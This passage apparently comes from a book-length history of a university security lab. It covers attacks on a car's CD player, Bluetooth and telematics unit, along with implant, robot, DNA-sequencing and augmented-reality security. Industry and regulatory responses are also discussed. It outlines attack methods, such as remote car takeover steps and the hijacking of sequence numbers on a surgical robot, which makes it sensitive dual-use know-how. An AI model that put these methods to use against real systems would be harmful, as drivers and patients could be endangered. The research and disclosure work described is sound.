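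#### A song and a mechanic's tool

The CD player was worth attacking because it was connected to the CAN bus. Many CD players are, for instance so that the car can play warning chimes through the speakers. One of the two flaws the researchers found was that the player would replace its own software from a disc containing a file with a particular name, unless the driver pressed the right button in response to a cryptic message. The carmaker used a different update method, so this one was probably left over in the supplier's code.

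The other flaw was in the software that reads music files. The team altered a song so that it played perfectly on a PC but, in the car, sent any messages they chose to the other control units. Someone could spread such a song through file-sharing sites. Savage described the attack at a conference five years later, as The Register reported in *Stop the music! Booby-trapped song carjacked vehicles* (2016). He said the song had to play for 18 seconds, according to UC San Diego CNS's *Stefan Savage Addresses Auto Security Vulnerabilities at USENIX Enigma Conference*. To find and exploit the flaw, the researchers had to write their own software to look inside the player as it ran, and they ruined numerous players while developing their attacks.

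The mechanic's tool looks more dangerous in the table than the song does. It is a box about the size of a paperback that plugs into the diagnostic port and connects the car to a workshop computer, often over WiFi. The same box worked with every current model from the manufacturer. It did not check who was connecting to it, so anyone on the workshop's network could reprogram a car while the box was plugged in.

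The box also ran commands that an outsider had inserted into its settings. The researchers used this flaw to install a program that would plant hidden software in every car the box later serviced, ready to act at a chosen time. They then turned the program into a worm, which searched for other boxes within range and infected them without further help. It was the only attack they rated "viral", and one of the easiest to develop. The mechanic would see nothing unusual. In effect, the worm overcomes the critics' objection because it relies on people who already have permission to plug devices into cars.

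#### Bluetooth

The car's telematics unit had Bluetooth so that drivers could make hands-free calls. The unit's software included a widely used Bluetooth package and custom code that connected it to the rest of the unit. In the custom code, the researchers saw more than twenty places where the program copied text without clearly checking its length. They investigated the first and found they could exploit it.

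Only a device that has paired with the car can use this flaw, but an attacker can go through the driver's own phone. The team wrote an innocent-looking Android app that waited for the phone to connect to a car of the right make and then attacked the car. They did not put the app in the public app store, but noted that others had gotten malicious apps into it. They rated the scale of this attack as large because one popular app could reach many cars.

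Alternatively, the attacker can pair their own device, which normally requires a PIN shown on the car's dashboard. The car answered pairing requests even when nobody inside had asked to pair a device, so a laptop could guess eight or nine PINs a minute. The average time to succeed was about ten hours, as expected for a four-digit PIN, which takes about 5,000 guesses on average. Three trials took 13.5, 12.5 and 0.25 hours.

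The engine has to be running throughout, and few people would drive for ten hours near the same attacker. The researchers argued that an attacker could try many cars at once. With a thousand cars, they expected to guess at least one PIN within a minute. The arithmetic is about right, but the attacker would still need equipment in range of all thousand cars as they drove off. Attacking through the driver's phone seems much more practical.

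#### The phone call

The telematics unit had its own phone number. It could use mobile data, but it made an ordinary voice call for critical jobs such as reporting a crash, because voice coverage was wider. A software modem turned the data into sounds, as dial-up modems did. Anyone who knew the number could call the car, so the researchers worked out how the sounds represented data and built a compatible modem on a laptop.

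The researchers found another buffer overflow. The modem software could deliver messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the code that received them was written for messages of no more than about 100. This flaw was not enough on its own, because an attack on it took at least 14 seconds to send over the slow connection, and the car hung up on callers who had not proved their identity within 12.

So the team looked at how the car checked a caller's identity. The car sent each caller a supposedly random challenge, but the challenges were often predictable because the random number generator started from the same point every time the unit switched on. For about one challenge in 256, the car would also accept a wrong answer if it had the right form. A laptop could therefore keep calling until it got one of those challenges, then request more time and send the attack. The paper gives an average of 128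 calls. If each call is an independent chance of one in 256, the average should be 256, but automated calling makes either number feasible. The driver would see and hear nothing. The attack was harder on a parked car, because the unit could switch off between calls and start again with the same challenge.

The researchers also found that the caller did not need to hear the car's replies. They recorded the attack as a sound file, put it on an iPod, and took control of the car by dialing it from an office phone and playing the file into the mouthpiece.

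### Two cars and one command

After breaking in, an attacker needs a way to send commands. The team programmed parts of the car to respond to a particular tire-pressure signal, a hidden message in an FM radio broadcast, and a Bluetooth device they controlled. In the most powerful method, the telematics unit used the car's own internet connection to join a chat channel on a server and carried out the commands it received there. In one test, two compromised cars more than 1,000 miles apart joined the same channel and responded simultaneously to a single command. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime.

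This test gave the clearest answer to the objection by showing that a computer attacker, unlike someone cutting brake lines, does not have to visit every car. It did not show that anyone would want to attack cars this way. Checkoway and colleagues called the idea of terrorists disabling thousands of brakes at once "highly speculative" and examined two more familiar crimes.

One was theft, in which a thief could call large numbers of cars, make the compromised ones send their locations and identification numbers, and choose the valuable ones. The researchers tested the last step by remotely unlocking their car, starting the engine, releasing the gear shift lock and bypassing the anti-theft system, so that an unskilled accomplice could drive it away. The accomplice drove only forward and backward because the steering lock was mechanical and the researchers did not want to break it.

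The other crime was surveillance. The team used the telematics unit's microphone, which was there for hands-free calls, to record conversations in the car and send them over the internet. They also had the car post its location on Twitter at intervals. Kevin Finisterre, a security consultant who had broken into a police cruiser's video system for a client, told Communications of the ACM that most people probably faced little risk, but that somebody who had sensitive conversations in a car might have more reason for concern. He also disagreed with those who took comfort in the skill required, since attackers can learn it or get help from somebody who has it.

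In March 2011, before the second paper appeared, Kohno and Savage briefed a National Academies committee that was looking into unintended acceleration in cars. In *The Electronics-Intensive Automobile*, part of its report from National Academies Press, the committee noted that the two had given no example of a real attack like theirs. It did describe a related incident from early 2010, in which a former car dealership employee allegedly used a repossession system to disable about 100 cars and set off their horns, stranding many owners. The incident supports the general worry, since somebody did attack cars remotely, apparently out of spite. But the cars contained a device installed to disable them, and the suspect had worked for the dealer, so it is weak evidence of how many people could break into an unmodified car. After fifteen years of such demonstrations, Savage acknowledged in *Research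 Only?* that there was still little evidence of similar attacks outside research.

The study was also limited to one model, and the manufacturer had made between 100,000 and 200,000 of them that year. The researchers used two cars to make sure the flaws were not peculiar to one. They thought some of the attacks would work on other models from the same maker, which often share parts, but did not test this. Scientific American's *Highway Robbery* reported that they had been careful to describe their success as the result of several years of work, not as a sign that cars had suddenly become vulnerable.

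### Where one company's code met another's

Checkoway and colleagues recommended mostly ordinary fixes. The car should refuse Bluetooth pairing unless the driver has asked for it, which alone would have stopped the PIN guessing. An incoming phone call should only wake the car, which would then call its own service center to collect any data. Programmers should check input lengths and remove tools that a finished car does not need. The researchers acknowledged that none of this was new in 2011, so they asked why carmakers had not already done it.

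Part of their answer was that nobody had been attacking cars. Until cars had wireless connections, anyone who could get close enough to tamper with the electronics could also do the damage by hand. Personal computers had gone through the same change when people connected them to the internet in the 1990s. The computer industry had waited for a major attack before acting, and the researchers did not want carmakers to do the same.

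The researchers noticed that "virtually all" of the flaws lay at the boundaries between code from different organizations. The software modem came from an outside company and seemed to work as intended, but the programmers who wrote the code connecting it to the rest of the telematics unit had assumed much shorter messages than the modem allowed. The Bluetooth flaw was also in connecting code, as was the flaw that let the worm into the mechanic's tool. The CD player was a different case, because the carmaker apparently did not know that its supplier had left the update feature in.

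"Virtually all" may be a little strong. The paper does not explain how the flaw in the music software or the faulty identity check fits the pattern, and both look like ordinary programming errors. The researchers were also searching for places where outside input enters the car, which tend to have a lot of connecting code. Even so, four flaws of this kind in unrelated parts of one car are unlikely to be a coincidence.

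The researchers traced the pattern to carmakers buying software the same way they bought mechanical parts. The carmaker writes a specification, a supplier delivers a finished component that meets it, and the carmaker fits the components together. Each supplier tests its own component against the specification. If the specification doesn't mention how long a message can be, two suppliers can make different assumptions and both pass their tests, because the flaw exists only when the two components are connected.

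By then only the carmaker is in a position to find it, and often can't. Suppliers treat their source code as a trade secret, so the carmaker frequently has no copy to inspect. The code may also change from one year to the next. The team found units from different model years that did practically the same job with completely different software, because the carmaker had changed suppliers. Kohno told Communications of the ACM that improving security calls for a "holistic view" of all the components in a car, which outsourcing makes hard "for even the manufacturer" to get.

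## Did the early warnings about cars and heart devices make them safer?

General Motors took about five years to fix the car that the two universities had hacked. The researchers had privately told the company and federal regulators, but did not name the maker or model in their papers. In 2015 the press reported that the car was a Chevrolet Impala with an OnStar telematics unit.

Millions of GM cars and trucks had the same flaw in the meantime, according to a summary of a *Wired* investigation published by Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, 2015). GM first tried to fix it in 2011 by working with the phone company Verizon to block OnStar units from connecting to any internet address except GM's own servers. This should have cut the cars off from an attacker's commands, but it failed, according to Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised to find that their*,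 which gave no reason. Softpedia dates the successful repair, an over-the-air update, to early 2015, while Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability that let hackers* puts it in late 2014.

Jeff Massimilla, GM's head of product cybersecurity, told *Wired* that five years earlier the company "was not structured optimally" to deal with the problem. UW CSE also blamed an unprepared industry more than negligence. Both had reasons to judge GM kindly, since Massimilla worked there and the department's own researchers had chosen to handle the matter quietly. But the failed attempt in 2011 suggests that the company was trying and didn't know how. That same year, Checkoway and colleagues wrote that many of the flaws "have or will soon be addressed", which was too optimistic about OnStar.

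The OnStar repair is the clearest effect of the car warnings. Few people outside GM, the government and the two universities knew which cars had the flaw, so the company probably had little other reason to fix it. The causes of later changes are harder to separate.

### The Jeep

In July 2015 two other security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the phone network while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a highway. They could control its brakes and transmission, and to some extent its steering, which the universities had not managed on the Impala. Foster and Koscher explain in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (2015) that Miller and Valasek steered the Jeep by imitating the messages its parking and lane-keeping assistants used to turn the wheel.

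Within days Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Fox News' *Is OnStar still susceptible to remote hack attacks* called this the first recall over hacking. Owners had to install new software through a USB port or visit a service center, but Chrysler could fix a related flaw in the phone network without their help.

The contrast with GM's five years changed Koscher's mind about secrecy. He told reporters that the team had kept quiet because they thought the industry could not yet issue a quick fix. After watching GM struggle, he came to believe that researchers should go public. In the conference talk *Modern Automotive Vulnerabilities*, Savage (2016) also listed the choice of disclosure method among the factors that drove the response of industry and government.

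Miller and Valasek told Chrysler about their work roughly nine months before the story appeared, and the company had already released a patch without a recall. Publicity therefore seems to have prompted the recall, but the patch already existed. GM had no patch ready in 2010 and no organization to write one, so the two cases are not closely comparable. A public demonstration might have made GM act faster, or it might only have told attackers which cars they could attack by phone.

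Neither repair changed the design of the CAN bus, which Foster and Koscher still considered open to attack in December 2015. Drivers were also giving attackers new ways in by adding plug-in devices. Insurers use one popular type to track how people drive. Foster, Koscher and two colleagues had broken into it by text message and through its built-in web server, which gave them full access to at least one of the car's networks.

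### Rules for carmakers

UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, made cybersecurity a condition of selling a car in the countries that apply it. Before a manufacturer can get a new model approved, an authority must certify the company's system for managing cyber risks over the vehicle's whole life. The company must then show that it has assessed and dealt with the risks to that model, and it must keep watching for attacks after the cars are on the road. The European Union has applied the regulation to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the gasoline Macan in the EU because the car's older electronics did not comply.

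Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard published in 2021, to show that they meet the regulation, though the regulation does not require it. The standard covers analyzing threats, testing components, and dividing responsibility between a carmaker and its suppliers.

As of 2026, Regulation 155 is still in force, and China has begun applying its own mandatory standard to new models. The United States has no equivalent. Its road safety agency publishes cybersecurity advice, but carmakers don't have to follow it.

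In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues described flaws that appear where one company's code interacts with another's. Regulation 155 addresses this problem by requiring carmakers to show how they manage risks from their suppliers. The similarity does not prove that the paper led to the rule. The UN's cybersecurity task force began work after the Jeep recall, and by then several groups had broken into cars from several manufacturers. An indirect influence is more plausible, because Miller and Valasek built on the two universities' papers and published much more of the technical detail.

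### Heart devices

The manufacturers first responded to the 2008 defibrillator study by reassuring people. In a statement that Schneier quoted, Medtronic, which made the tested device, said it knew of no unauthorized hacking in more than thirty years of communicating with implants by radio. It added that newer models with a longer range had better security. St. Jude Medical, a competitor, said it protected its implants with "proprietary techniques".

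Neither assurance held up well. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in St. Jude's implants and the monitors that patients keep at home. It took the findings to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, without first reporting them to St. Jude. Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's share price would fall and then published the findings. St. Jude called the report false and misleading, and sued. The report's most alarming exhibit was a screenshot that supposedly showed an implant crashed by radio. Researchers at the University of Michigan, where Kevin Fu of the defibrillator study now had a laboratory, undermined this evidence by showing that the same error display could appear when the device was not properly connected.

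In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, confirmed other flaws that could let an attacker reach the implants through the home monitors. That August the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers from the same company, which Abbott had bought. Patients needed a clinic visit for new software, but not surgery. It seems to have been the first recall of implants over a security flaw.

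In March 2019, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that the longer-range radio system in many Medtronic defibrillators had neither encryption nor authentication. Halperin and colleagues had found the same two gaps eleven years earlier. The warning covered some models that were already on sale when Medtronic gave its reassurance in 2008.

In *Medical Device Security*, the blogger august argues that the eight years of laboratory papers and conference demonstrations before MedSec produced no recall, no mandatory standard and no visible change in the devices on sale. The 2019 warning supports much of this. But the FDA had published security advice for manufacturers in 2014, and in 2015 it told hospitals to stop using one model of infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital's network could change the dose. It had also hired William Maisel, a cardiologist and senior author of the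 2008 study, in 2010. Fu followed in 2021 as its acting director of medical device cybersecurity. Neither man was from the University of Washington, but their appointments are probably the best evidence that the study influenced the regulator.

Congress made security compulsory in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the main US law on food, drugs and medical devices. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since March 2023, a manufacturer applying to sell a new one has had to submit three things:

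- a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device is on sale, including a way to handle reports from outside researchers;
- evidence of processes that keep the device reasonably secure, with updates and patches;
- a list of the software components in it.

The FDA also asks for a threat model and security test results in guidance it revised in June 2025 to explain the new law. The guidance is not binding, but the agency can refuse an application that does not meet section 524B. Because the law covers new applications, people can still have older implants that the FDA approved without any of this.

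It is hard to say how much the 2008 laboratory experiment influenced section 524B. By 2022 criminals had repeatedly shut down hospital computers for ransom, which probably gave Congress a more pressing reason to act than the experiment did. Worry about implants also predated the experiment. In 2007 Vice President Dick Cheney's doctor switched off the wireless function of Cheney's defibrillator, although Cheney kept this private until a television interview in 2013.

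Other computer scientists have given the early papers a good deal of credit. A leading security conference gave Test of Time awards to the defibrillator study in 2019 and the first car study in 2020. The car work also won a 2021 Golden Goose Award, which honors federally funded research of unexpected value.

### What to publish

Halperin and colleagues identified the defibrillator but left out details of the attacks and scenarios for using them on a patient. The car researchers explained the flaws much more fully but concealed the make and model. As a result, a patient in 2008 could ask a doctor whether their implant was the model in the news, while the owner of a 2009 Impala could not find out for years that their car was the model studied.

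Kohno later worked with Yasemin Acar, a fellow security researcher, and Wulf Loh, a moral philosopher, to find a better way to argue about such choices. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), they admit that Kohno and Acar had previously relied on the feeling that "having thought carefully and talked with others, I think this is right". The two had also seen committees that select conference papers disagree about whether a study was ethical, perhaps because members were using different moral theories without realizing it.

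The paper compares two kinds of ethical theory. A *consequentialist* judges an action by its results, adding up the benefits and harms. A *deontologist* asks what duties people have and what rights others hold against them. In the strict version of deontology that Kohno and colleagues use, violating a right is wrong even if the total result would be better.

One of their scenarios comes from the 2008 study. A company makes an implant that extends a patient's life by ten years on average, then goes bankrupt. About 85,000 people in the United States have the device, and doctors are still implanting the leftover stock. Researchers discover a flaw that nobody can repair. They can tell everyone or no one, and they know that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if they publish it, and that publishing it would teach the field nothing new.

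A consequentialist would keep quiet. If told, some patients would have the implant removed or refuse one, and others would keep it and live in fear. The paper doesn't estimate how many would do either, but if one in a thousand of the 85,000 patients had a new implant removed, 85 people would lose an average of ten years of life each, or 850 years in total. Speaking up would bring no benefit, because the scenario assumes there will be no attack. The answer is the same whether one counts health, happiness or the satisfaction of preferences, since the scenario also assumes that most patients would rather not have known.

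A deontologist would publish the flaw, because hiding it would violate patients' right to informed consent and to make decisions about their own bodies. Patients have this right even though most of them would prefer not to know. Kohno and colleagues compare disclosure to the warnings in television advertisements for medicines.

Both sides accept that the danger is zero, so better evidence about attackers would not settle their disagreement. The three researchers put the choice to readers in an informal poll and found opinions split, according to their shorter article, *Computer Security Research, Moral Dilemmas, and Ethical Frameworks* (2023).

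The scenario is deliberately artificial. Kohno and colleagues started with dozens of more realistic cases, but many had an obvious answer or depended on facts that nobody could know. They kept cases in which the two theories clearly disagree, so the paper cannot show how often they disagree in practice. In 2008, both theories probably would have supported publication. Medtronic was still in business and could improve its next models, and much of the industry had yet to take the problem seriously, so publication had large benefits for future patients. It also respected existing patients' right to know.

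Both arguments become more complicated if there is some chance of an attack. The consequentialist has to estimate whether attackers already know about the flaw and whether publicity would make them more willing to use it. The deontologist has to consider the rights of any patients whom publication would expose to attack.

Kohno and colleagues also describe seven variants of a scenario about when to tell a manufacturer about a flaw. In the simplest, the researchers clearly should tell the company before they tell the public. The right choice is less clear if the company would sue to block publication and leave its customers unprotected, or if a lawsuit would keep a doctoral student from graduating. None of the seven is about how long a company that is willing to fix the flaw may take, which was the difficulty with GM.

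### Alarm over attacks that nobody makes

A reader with a pacemaker replied to Schneier's 2008 post by listing things that already endangered the device, including anti-shoplifting gates, chainsaws and small gasoline engines. The reader did not plan to worry about hackers as well, and told the researchers to "find something real to report".

Another commenter, using the name Dirty Jake, made the stronger objection that secure communication makes an implant more complicated, and some of the extra parts will fail. Across enough patients, those failures will hurt somebody. Nobody was known to have attacked a pacemaker, so the commenter concluded that, on the available evidence, adding security would do more harm than good.

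The 2017 recall allows a rough test of this argument. Abbott told doctors that, going by earlier software updates, about 0.003% of the pacemakers might stop working completely. If all 465,000 patients had the update, that would be

465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14 pacemakers.

By comparison, neither the company nor the FDA knew of any patient whom an attacker had harmed. The failures would happen in a clinic, where staff could respond, but the commenter was right that security carries medical risk. That risk is a reason to find flaws early, because a manufacturer that designs security into a new model can test it before any patient depends on it. A manufacturer that adds security later has to update devices that are keeping people alive.

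There is little sign that the warnings alarmed patients. Most of the patients Denning and colleagues interviewed were not worried about tampering, but all of them had accepted an implant, so the study would not have included anyone who had refused one out of fear.

The lack of known attacks on implants is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, Kramer, Baker and colleagues studied how the FDA tracks problems in devices already on the market. They found that federal records of security and privacy problems differed sharply from those of individual healthcare providers. Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that a malicious command could look like an ordinary malfunction. But this argument applies to any threat that leaves no trace, so it only justifies looking harder for attacks.

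The objection is now much weaker for cars, because thieves routinely use electronics. The most common method is a relay attack. One thief stands near the house with a device that picks up the signal from a keyless fob inside, and another relays it to the car, which unlocks and starts as if the owner were there. A Swiss team had demonstrated this attack by early 2011. In February 2025 the British government said that criminals used electronic devices in about 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales.

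A less common method works because the CAN bus doesn't identify senders. Thieves used it to steal a Toyota from Ian Tabor, a security researcher in London. Tabor and the engineer Ken Tindell worked out how the theft was done and published their explanation in 2023. The thieves had pulled away part of the bumper and unplugged a headlight to reach the CAN bus. They had then connected a device, hidden in the case of a portable speaker, that broadcast a false message that a valid key was present.

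Critics in 2010 said that an attacker with physical access to a car could simply cut the brake lines. That objection doesn't apply to thieves, who need the car to work. Checkoway and colleagues were right to consider theft a more likely motive than terrorism, though the thieves in London had to work beside the front wheel instead of breaking in through a phone call to the car. Nobody seems to have documented a case, outside research, of an attacker remotely taking control of a moving car's brakes.

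## Which other new technologies did the lab test, and how did it come to attack machine perception?

Besides studying cars and heart devices, members of the lab looked for flaws in household robots, surgical robots, DNA sequencing and augmented reality between 2008 and 2023. *Neurosecurity* (2009), a paper by Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno, is about the security of devices connected to the nervous system.

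### Household robots

In October 2008 the lab bought three household robots sold to consumers. The Rovio ($350) was a webcam on wheels that adults could use to check on the house or visit elderly relatives remotely. The Spykee ($300) was a similar robot for children. Both were new that year. The RoboSapien V2 (about $250) was a walking toy with hands that could grip. Toy robots already had a large market. The original RoboSapien had sold 1.5 million units in its first five months.

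In *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (2009), Denning, Matuszek and colleagues considered attackers who could intercept or send messages from within WiFi range of the house or over the internet. A nearby attacker might be a stranger driving past, or a neighbor with plenty of time to break into the home network.

The Rovio sent its owner's login details and its video without encryption. The owner could set a password, but anyone who could reach the robot over the network could watch through its camera without one. The Spykee encrypted its connection when the owner was away from home, but did not check who was at the other end. The researchers put their own computer in the middle of this connection and obtained the login. An attacker with the login could drive the robot around a child's bedroom and watch. The Spykee chimed when somebody logged on, but the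 attacker could immediately turn down its speaker.

The researchers could not do anything harmful with the RoboSapien alone. It could pick up a set of keys, but it couldn't open a door or light a match, and it had no way to send pictures. So they had it hold up the keys while another robot, the Rovio, photographed them. Other researchers had already shown how to copy a key from a photograph, but the team did not make a copy.

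This is a poor burglary plan, because the attacker has to place an infrared repeater in the house beforehand to control the RoboSapien, and could probably photograph the keys in person while there. The experiment is more useful as evidence for product testers that two products can be harmless separately but dangerous in the same room. The lab later found another case. Kohno reports in *Some example UW security lab projects, related to emerging technologies* that a hacked home-automation system could make a compact fluorescent bulb pop, even though the bulb had no network connection.

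Denning and colleagues admitted that most of the flaws would not matter on a home network with good encryption. But the owner has to set up the network correctly, and the Rovio the researchers bought supported only an old form of WiFi encryption that attackers already knew how to crack.

Kohno later judged that the study was "maybe too early", which qualifies the lab's rule of looking where nobody else is looking yet. The team had presented the work to researchers designing household technology and had written advice for owners, but Kohno also noted that follow-through is important. For the car, the lab could talk to a manufacturer and a regulator, which both had an obvious reason to listen.

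### A surgical robot

In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues attacked the Raven II, a two-armed robot that a surgeon can operate remotely. Twelve universities used it for research. The University of Washington noted that year that it was not approved for patients. Surgeons normally used approved robots from the same room, over a wired connection, which would have made these attacks much harder. The study was about a possible future in which surgeons operate remotely on people in disaster areas or on battlefields, with a drone or satellite carrying part of the signal.

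Washington's electrical engineers deserve most of the credit. Bonaci was a doctoral student in their BioRobotics Lab, and engineers at the university had developed the robot. Kohno and one undergraduate came from computer science.

The assumed attackers could not touch the robot or the surgeon's controls, but had access to the network between them. Some could only read messages and add their own. Others could get between the two machines and delay, discard or change messages.

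Twenty engineering and computer science students used the robot to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. When the attacking computer delayed the messages, in most tests by no more than about half a second, the task took about five times as long on average, according to the paper. The individual times it gives for three students suggest a larger effect. Those students averaged 46 seconds without delays and 310 seconds with them, nearly seven times as long. But the times varied so much that neither average is very reliable. One student took 87 seconds under one kind of delay and 745 under another.

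People coped better when the attacker altered their commands. Five students rated the difficulty of working under these attacks, and all finished the task. They adjusted within about a second and a half, even when the attack reversed the movements of the robot's arms. But random combinations of changes made people drop blocks or move an arm out of bounds. A surgeon might adapt as quickly, but a second and a half of wrong movement is more serious inside a patient than on a pegboard.

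The most effective attack took complete control of the Raven II robot in three steps. Each command has a sequence number, and the robot acts only on commands with a higher number than the last one it accepted.

1. The attacker reads one of the surgeon's messages to learn the current number.
2. The attacker sends a command with a number that is higher by less than 1,000. The robot's software treats the gap as messages lost on the way and carries out the command.
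3. The surgeon's real commands now have numbers that are too low, so the robot discards them and follows the attacker's.

Like emergency access to the defibrillator, the robot's emergency stop is a safety feature that an attacker could also exploit. It halts the robot if a command would move an arm too fast or too far, which protects the patient and anyone nearby. A single false command of this kind stopped the robot, and repeating it kept anyone from restarting the operation.

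Bonaci and colleagues recommended that the robot verify the source of every message. They tested encryption on an ordinary computer, where it used about three extra megabytes of memory and no noticeable extra processing. Encryption would prevent the takeover, but it would not stop an attacker from delaying messages or flooding the network. Encrypting the video might also slow it down too much for surgery.

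### A computer attack made of DNA

DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical units in a DNA sample, was widely used by 2017. Sequencing a human genome with machines from Illumina, the dominant manufacturer, cost about $100,000 in 2009 and $1,000 in 2014. Many laboratories sent their samples to outside facilities, and a public archive held nearly ten quadrillion units of sequence.

In *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*, Ney, Koscher and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who sends a sample to a sequencing facility or uploads a file to a shared database. They wanted to know whether an attacker could use a strand of DNA to take over the computer that analyzes it.

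A strand is a chain of four kinds of unit, called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The program that the team attacked stored each base as two bits:

A = 00, C = 01, G = 10, T = 11.

Four bases therefore make one byte, which is enough for one character of text. For example, the character "9" is 00111001 in binary. This splits into the pairs 00, 11, 10 and 01, which are encoded as ATGC.

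The team's first attack program was 94 bytes long, or 376 bases, and the company that makes DNA to order could not produce it. The sequence repeated itself and had thirteen Ts in a row. Parts of it also had too few Cs and Gs, which help hold a strand together. The second program was 43 bytes long, or 172 bases, plus four that a bug in the researchers' software added. They had to change one digit of a network address from 3, which is encoded as ATAT, to 9, which includes a C and a G. The company's price for a strand of this length was $89.

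The researchers sequenced the DNA and gave the resulting file to the program, which immediately connected to their server and let them control the computer.

However, they had weakened the program first. They took fqzcomp, a real tool for compressing DNA data, and added a buffer overflow, the same kind of flaw they had found in the car. They also switched off the standard protections that make such flaws harder to exploit. They set aside so little memory that any sequence of the length their machine was producing, even a harmless one, would have overflowed it, so nobody could have used this version for real work.

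The experiment showed for the first time that malicious code can survive being turned into a molecule and read back again. It did not show that an attacker could have taken over a working laboratory by mailing it a test tube. On their University of Washington page for the public, *Computer Security and Privacy in DNA Sequencing*, the researchers called the attack "hypothetical" and said there was no cause for alarm.

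The attack was also unreliable. A sequencing machine produces many separate copies of a short strand, called reads, and one wrong base is enough to break the code. In this test 76.2% of the reads had no errors. But the machine reads strands in either direction, and only 49.1% of the error-free ones were the right way around. The share that could work was therefore

0.762 × 0.491 ≈ 0.374, or 37.4%.

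The program crashed on the first read it processed, so the attack succeeded only if that read was good. The machine produced four files, and the attack worked with one of them.

In the second half of the study, which is more relevant to real laboratories, Ney and colleagues examined thirteen programs for analyzing DNA, nearly all of them in regular use by biologists. They counted calls to functions known to be unsafe and found an average of 2.0 per thousand lines of code, compared with 0.19 in ten programs that have to withstand attacks from the internet, such as web servers. The two groups had about the same number of fixed-size buffers. A count of risky functions is only a rough sign of trouble, but the team then looked for actual flaws and quickly found overflows in three of the thirteen programs. They used these to crash the programs but did not develop them into full attacks.

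None of the three flaws seems to have been exploitable with DNA on the most common sequencing machines. One flaw required a read of more than 2,000 bases and another a read of more than 5,000, but those machines read a few hundred at a time. The third was in the handling of a text header, which does not come from the DNA. An attacker would have found it much easier to upload a malicious file.

The team also discovered a leak by accident. Their sample shared the machine with seven others, and the machine sometimes assigned a read to the wrong sample. Biologists already knew this caused errors. Ney and colleagues treated it as a security problem because an attacker could use it to see other people's data or add false data to their results. The team recovered only 0.007% of one neighboring sample, and their attack sequence appeared 37 times in that sample's file.

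### Augmented reality

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated images, sounds or sensations to a person's experience of the real world, for example through a headset or a car windshield. Roesner, Kohno and David Molnar of Microsoft Research submitted a paper on AR security to a workshop in May 2011, two years before Google released its Glass headset. The workshop rejected it. The three published a revised version, *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality Systems*, in 2014 and the unchanged original, *Augmented Reality*, in 2021.

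By 2017 the augmented-reality phone game Pokémon Go had earned over $600 million in three months, but augmented-reality headsets were still rare. Microsoft had released its HoloLens only in an edition for developers. In *Securing Augmented Reality Output*, Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues (2017) assumed that users could trust the headset's operating system but not its apps, which might be malicious or just badly written. An app could hide a pedestrian or another app's collision warning, or startle a driver. Microsoft advised developers not to block too much of the user's view, but the HoloLens did not enforce this.

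Lebeck and colleagues built a prototype called Arya, which checks apps' visual output against a set of rules before the user sees it. Each rule has a condition and an action. For example, if a virtual object blocks the view of a real person, Arya makes the object partly transparent. In tests on simulated scenes, Arya prevented the problems its rules covered, and the researchers found the loss of speed acceptable.

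The simulation left out a hard part of the problem, recognizing people and road signs through a camera, which a real headset must do before it can apply rules about them. In *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality*, Roesner and Kohno (2021) listed failures caused by unreliable sensor data among the remaining problems. An attacker who could make the headset misrecognize a pedestrian could presumably get around the rule protecting that person.

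They also acknowledged that until recently they had only theorized about how such attacks affect users. Kaiming Cheng, a doctoral student, tested some of them with Roesner, Kohno and another colleague in a 2023 study of 21 people. In one type of attack, which Roesner (2023) describes in *Emerging Technologies*, the headset showed false or duplicate red and green signals to provoke a wrong reaction or delay a right one. The attacks affected how people performed, and some participants still did worse after an attack stopped. Others developed ways to protect themselves, which sometimes backfired. The study was small and took place in a laboratory, so it can't show how drivers would behave on a road.

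In *Who is thinking about security and privacy for augmented reality* (2017), Roesner made the lab's usual case for acting early. Four years later, she and Kohno reported that AR glasses and headsets were still not in wide use and that the companies making them had largely not addressed the problems. Some companies had become more interested, and several had sent people to a meeting at Washington in 2019. But the case for starting early is harder to test for AR than for cars, because AR had few users to protect and few products to fix.

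### Cards, a game and science fiction

Each of these projects began with someone imagining how people might misuse a technology. The lab also made tools to help others imagine such misuse.

Denning and Kohno worked with Batya Friedman, a Washington researcher on technology and human values, to develop the **Security Cards**, a deck of 42 cards for brainstorming about threats. Its four suits cover the harm an attack could do to people and the attacker's motives, resources, and methods. A group designing a smart lock might draw a card about a personal grudge and realize that it had considered only burglars.

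Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute later compared the cards with two other threat-modeling methods. The cards helped people find almost every type of threat, but also led them to report many that were not real. This is probably acceptable in the first hour of a project, when missing a threat is worse than discussing an unrealistic one. The cards are less useful to a company that has to decide what to fix.

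Control-Alt-Hack is a card game in which players work for a security company and go on missions. It is meant more to raise awareness of computer security and change how people see the field than to teach technical skills. Its designers sent free copies to about 150 teachers and heard back from 22. Of the 14 who had used it in class, 11 said it had made their students more aware of security as a complex and interesting subject. Teachers who liked the game were probably more likely to reply, and their impressions do not show whether students became better at noticing flaws.

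The lab used **science-fiction prototyping** in its research, and Kohno used it in his teaching. The rejected AR paper included short fictional scenes, and Kohno later wrote a novella, *Our Reality* (2021), about a society where only some people have AR. It is hard to establish whether such fiction leads to safer designs.

### From malicious data to misread objects

The researchers attacked the defibrillator and the surgical robot by sending commands that the machines should have refused. The altered song in the car and the strand of DNA were instead material that the machines were supposed to read. A stop sign with stickers on it is similar. A self-driving car has to look at signs, and anyone can alter them.

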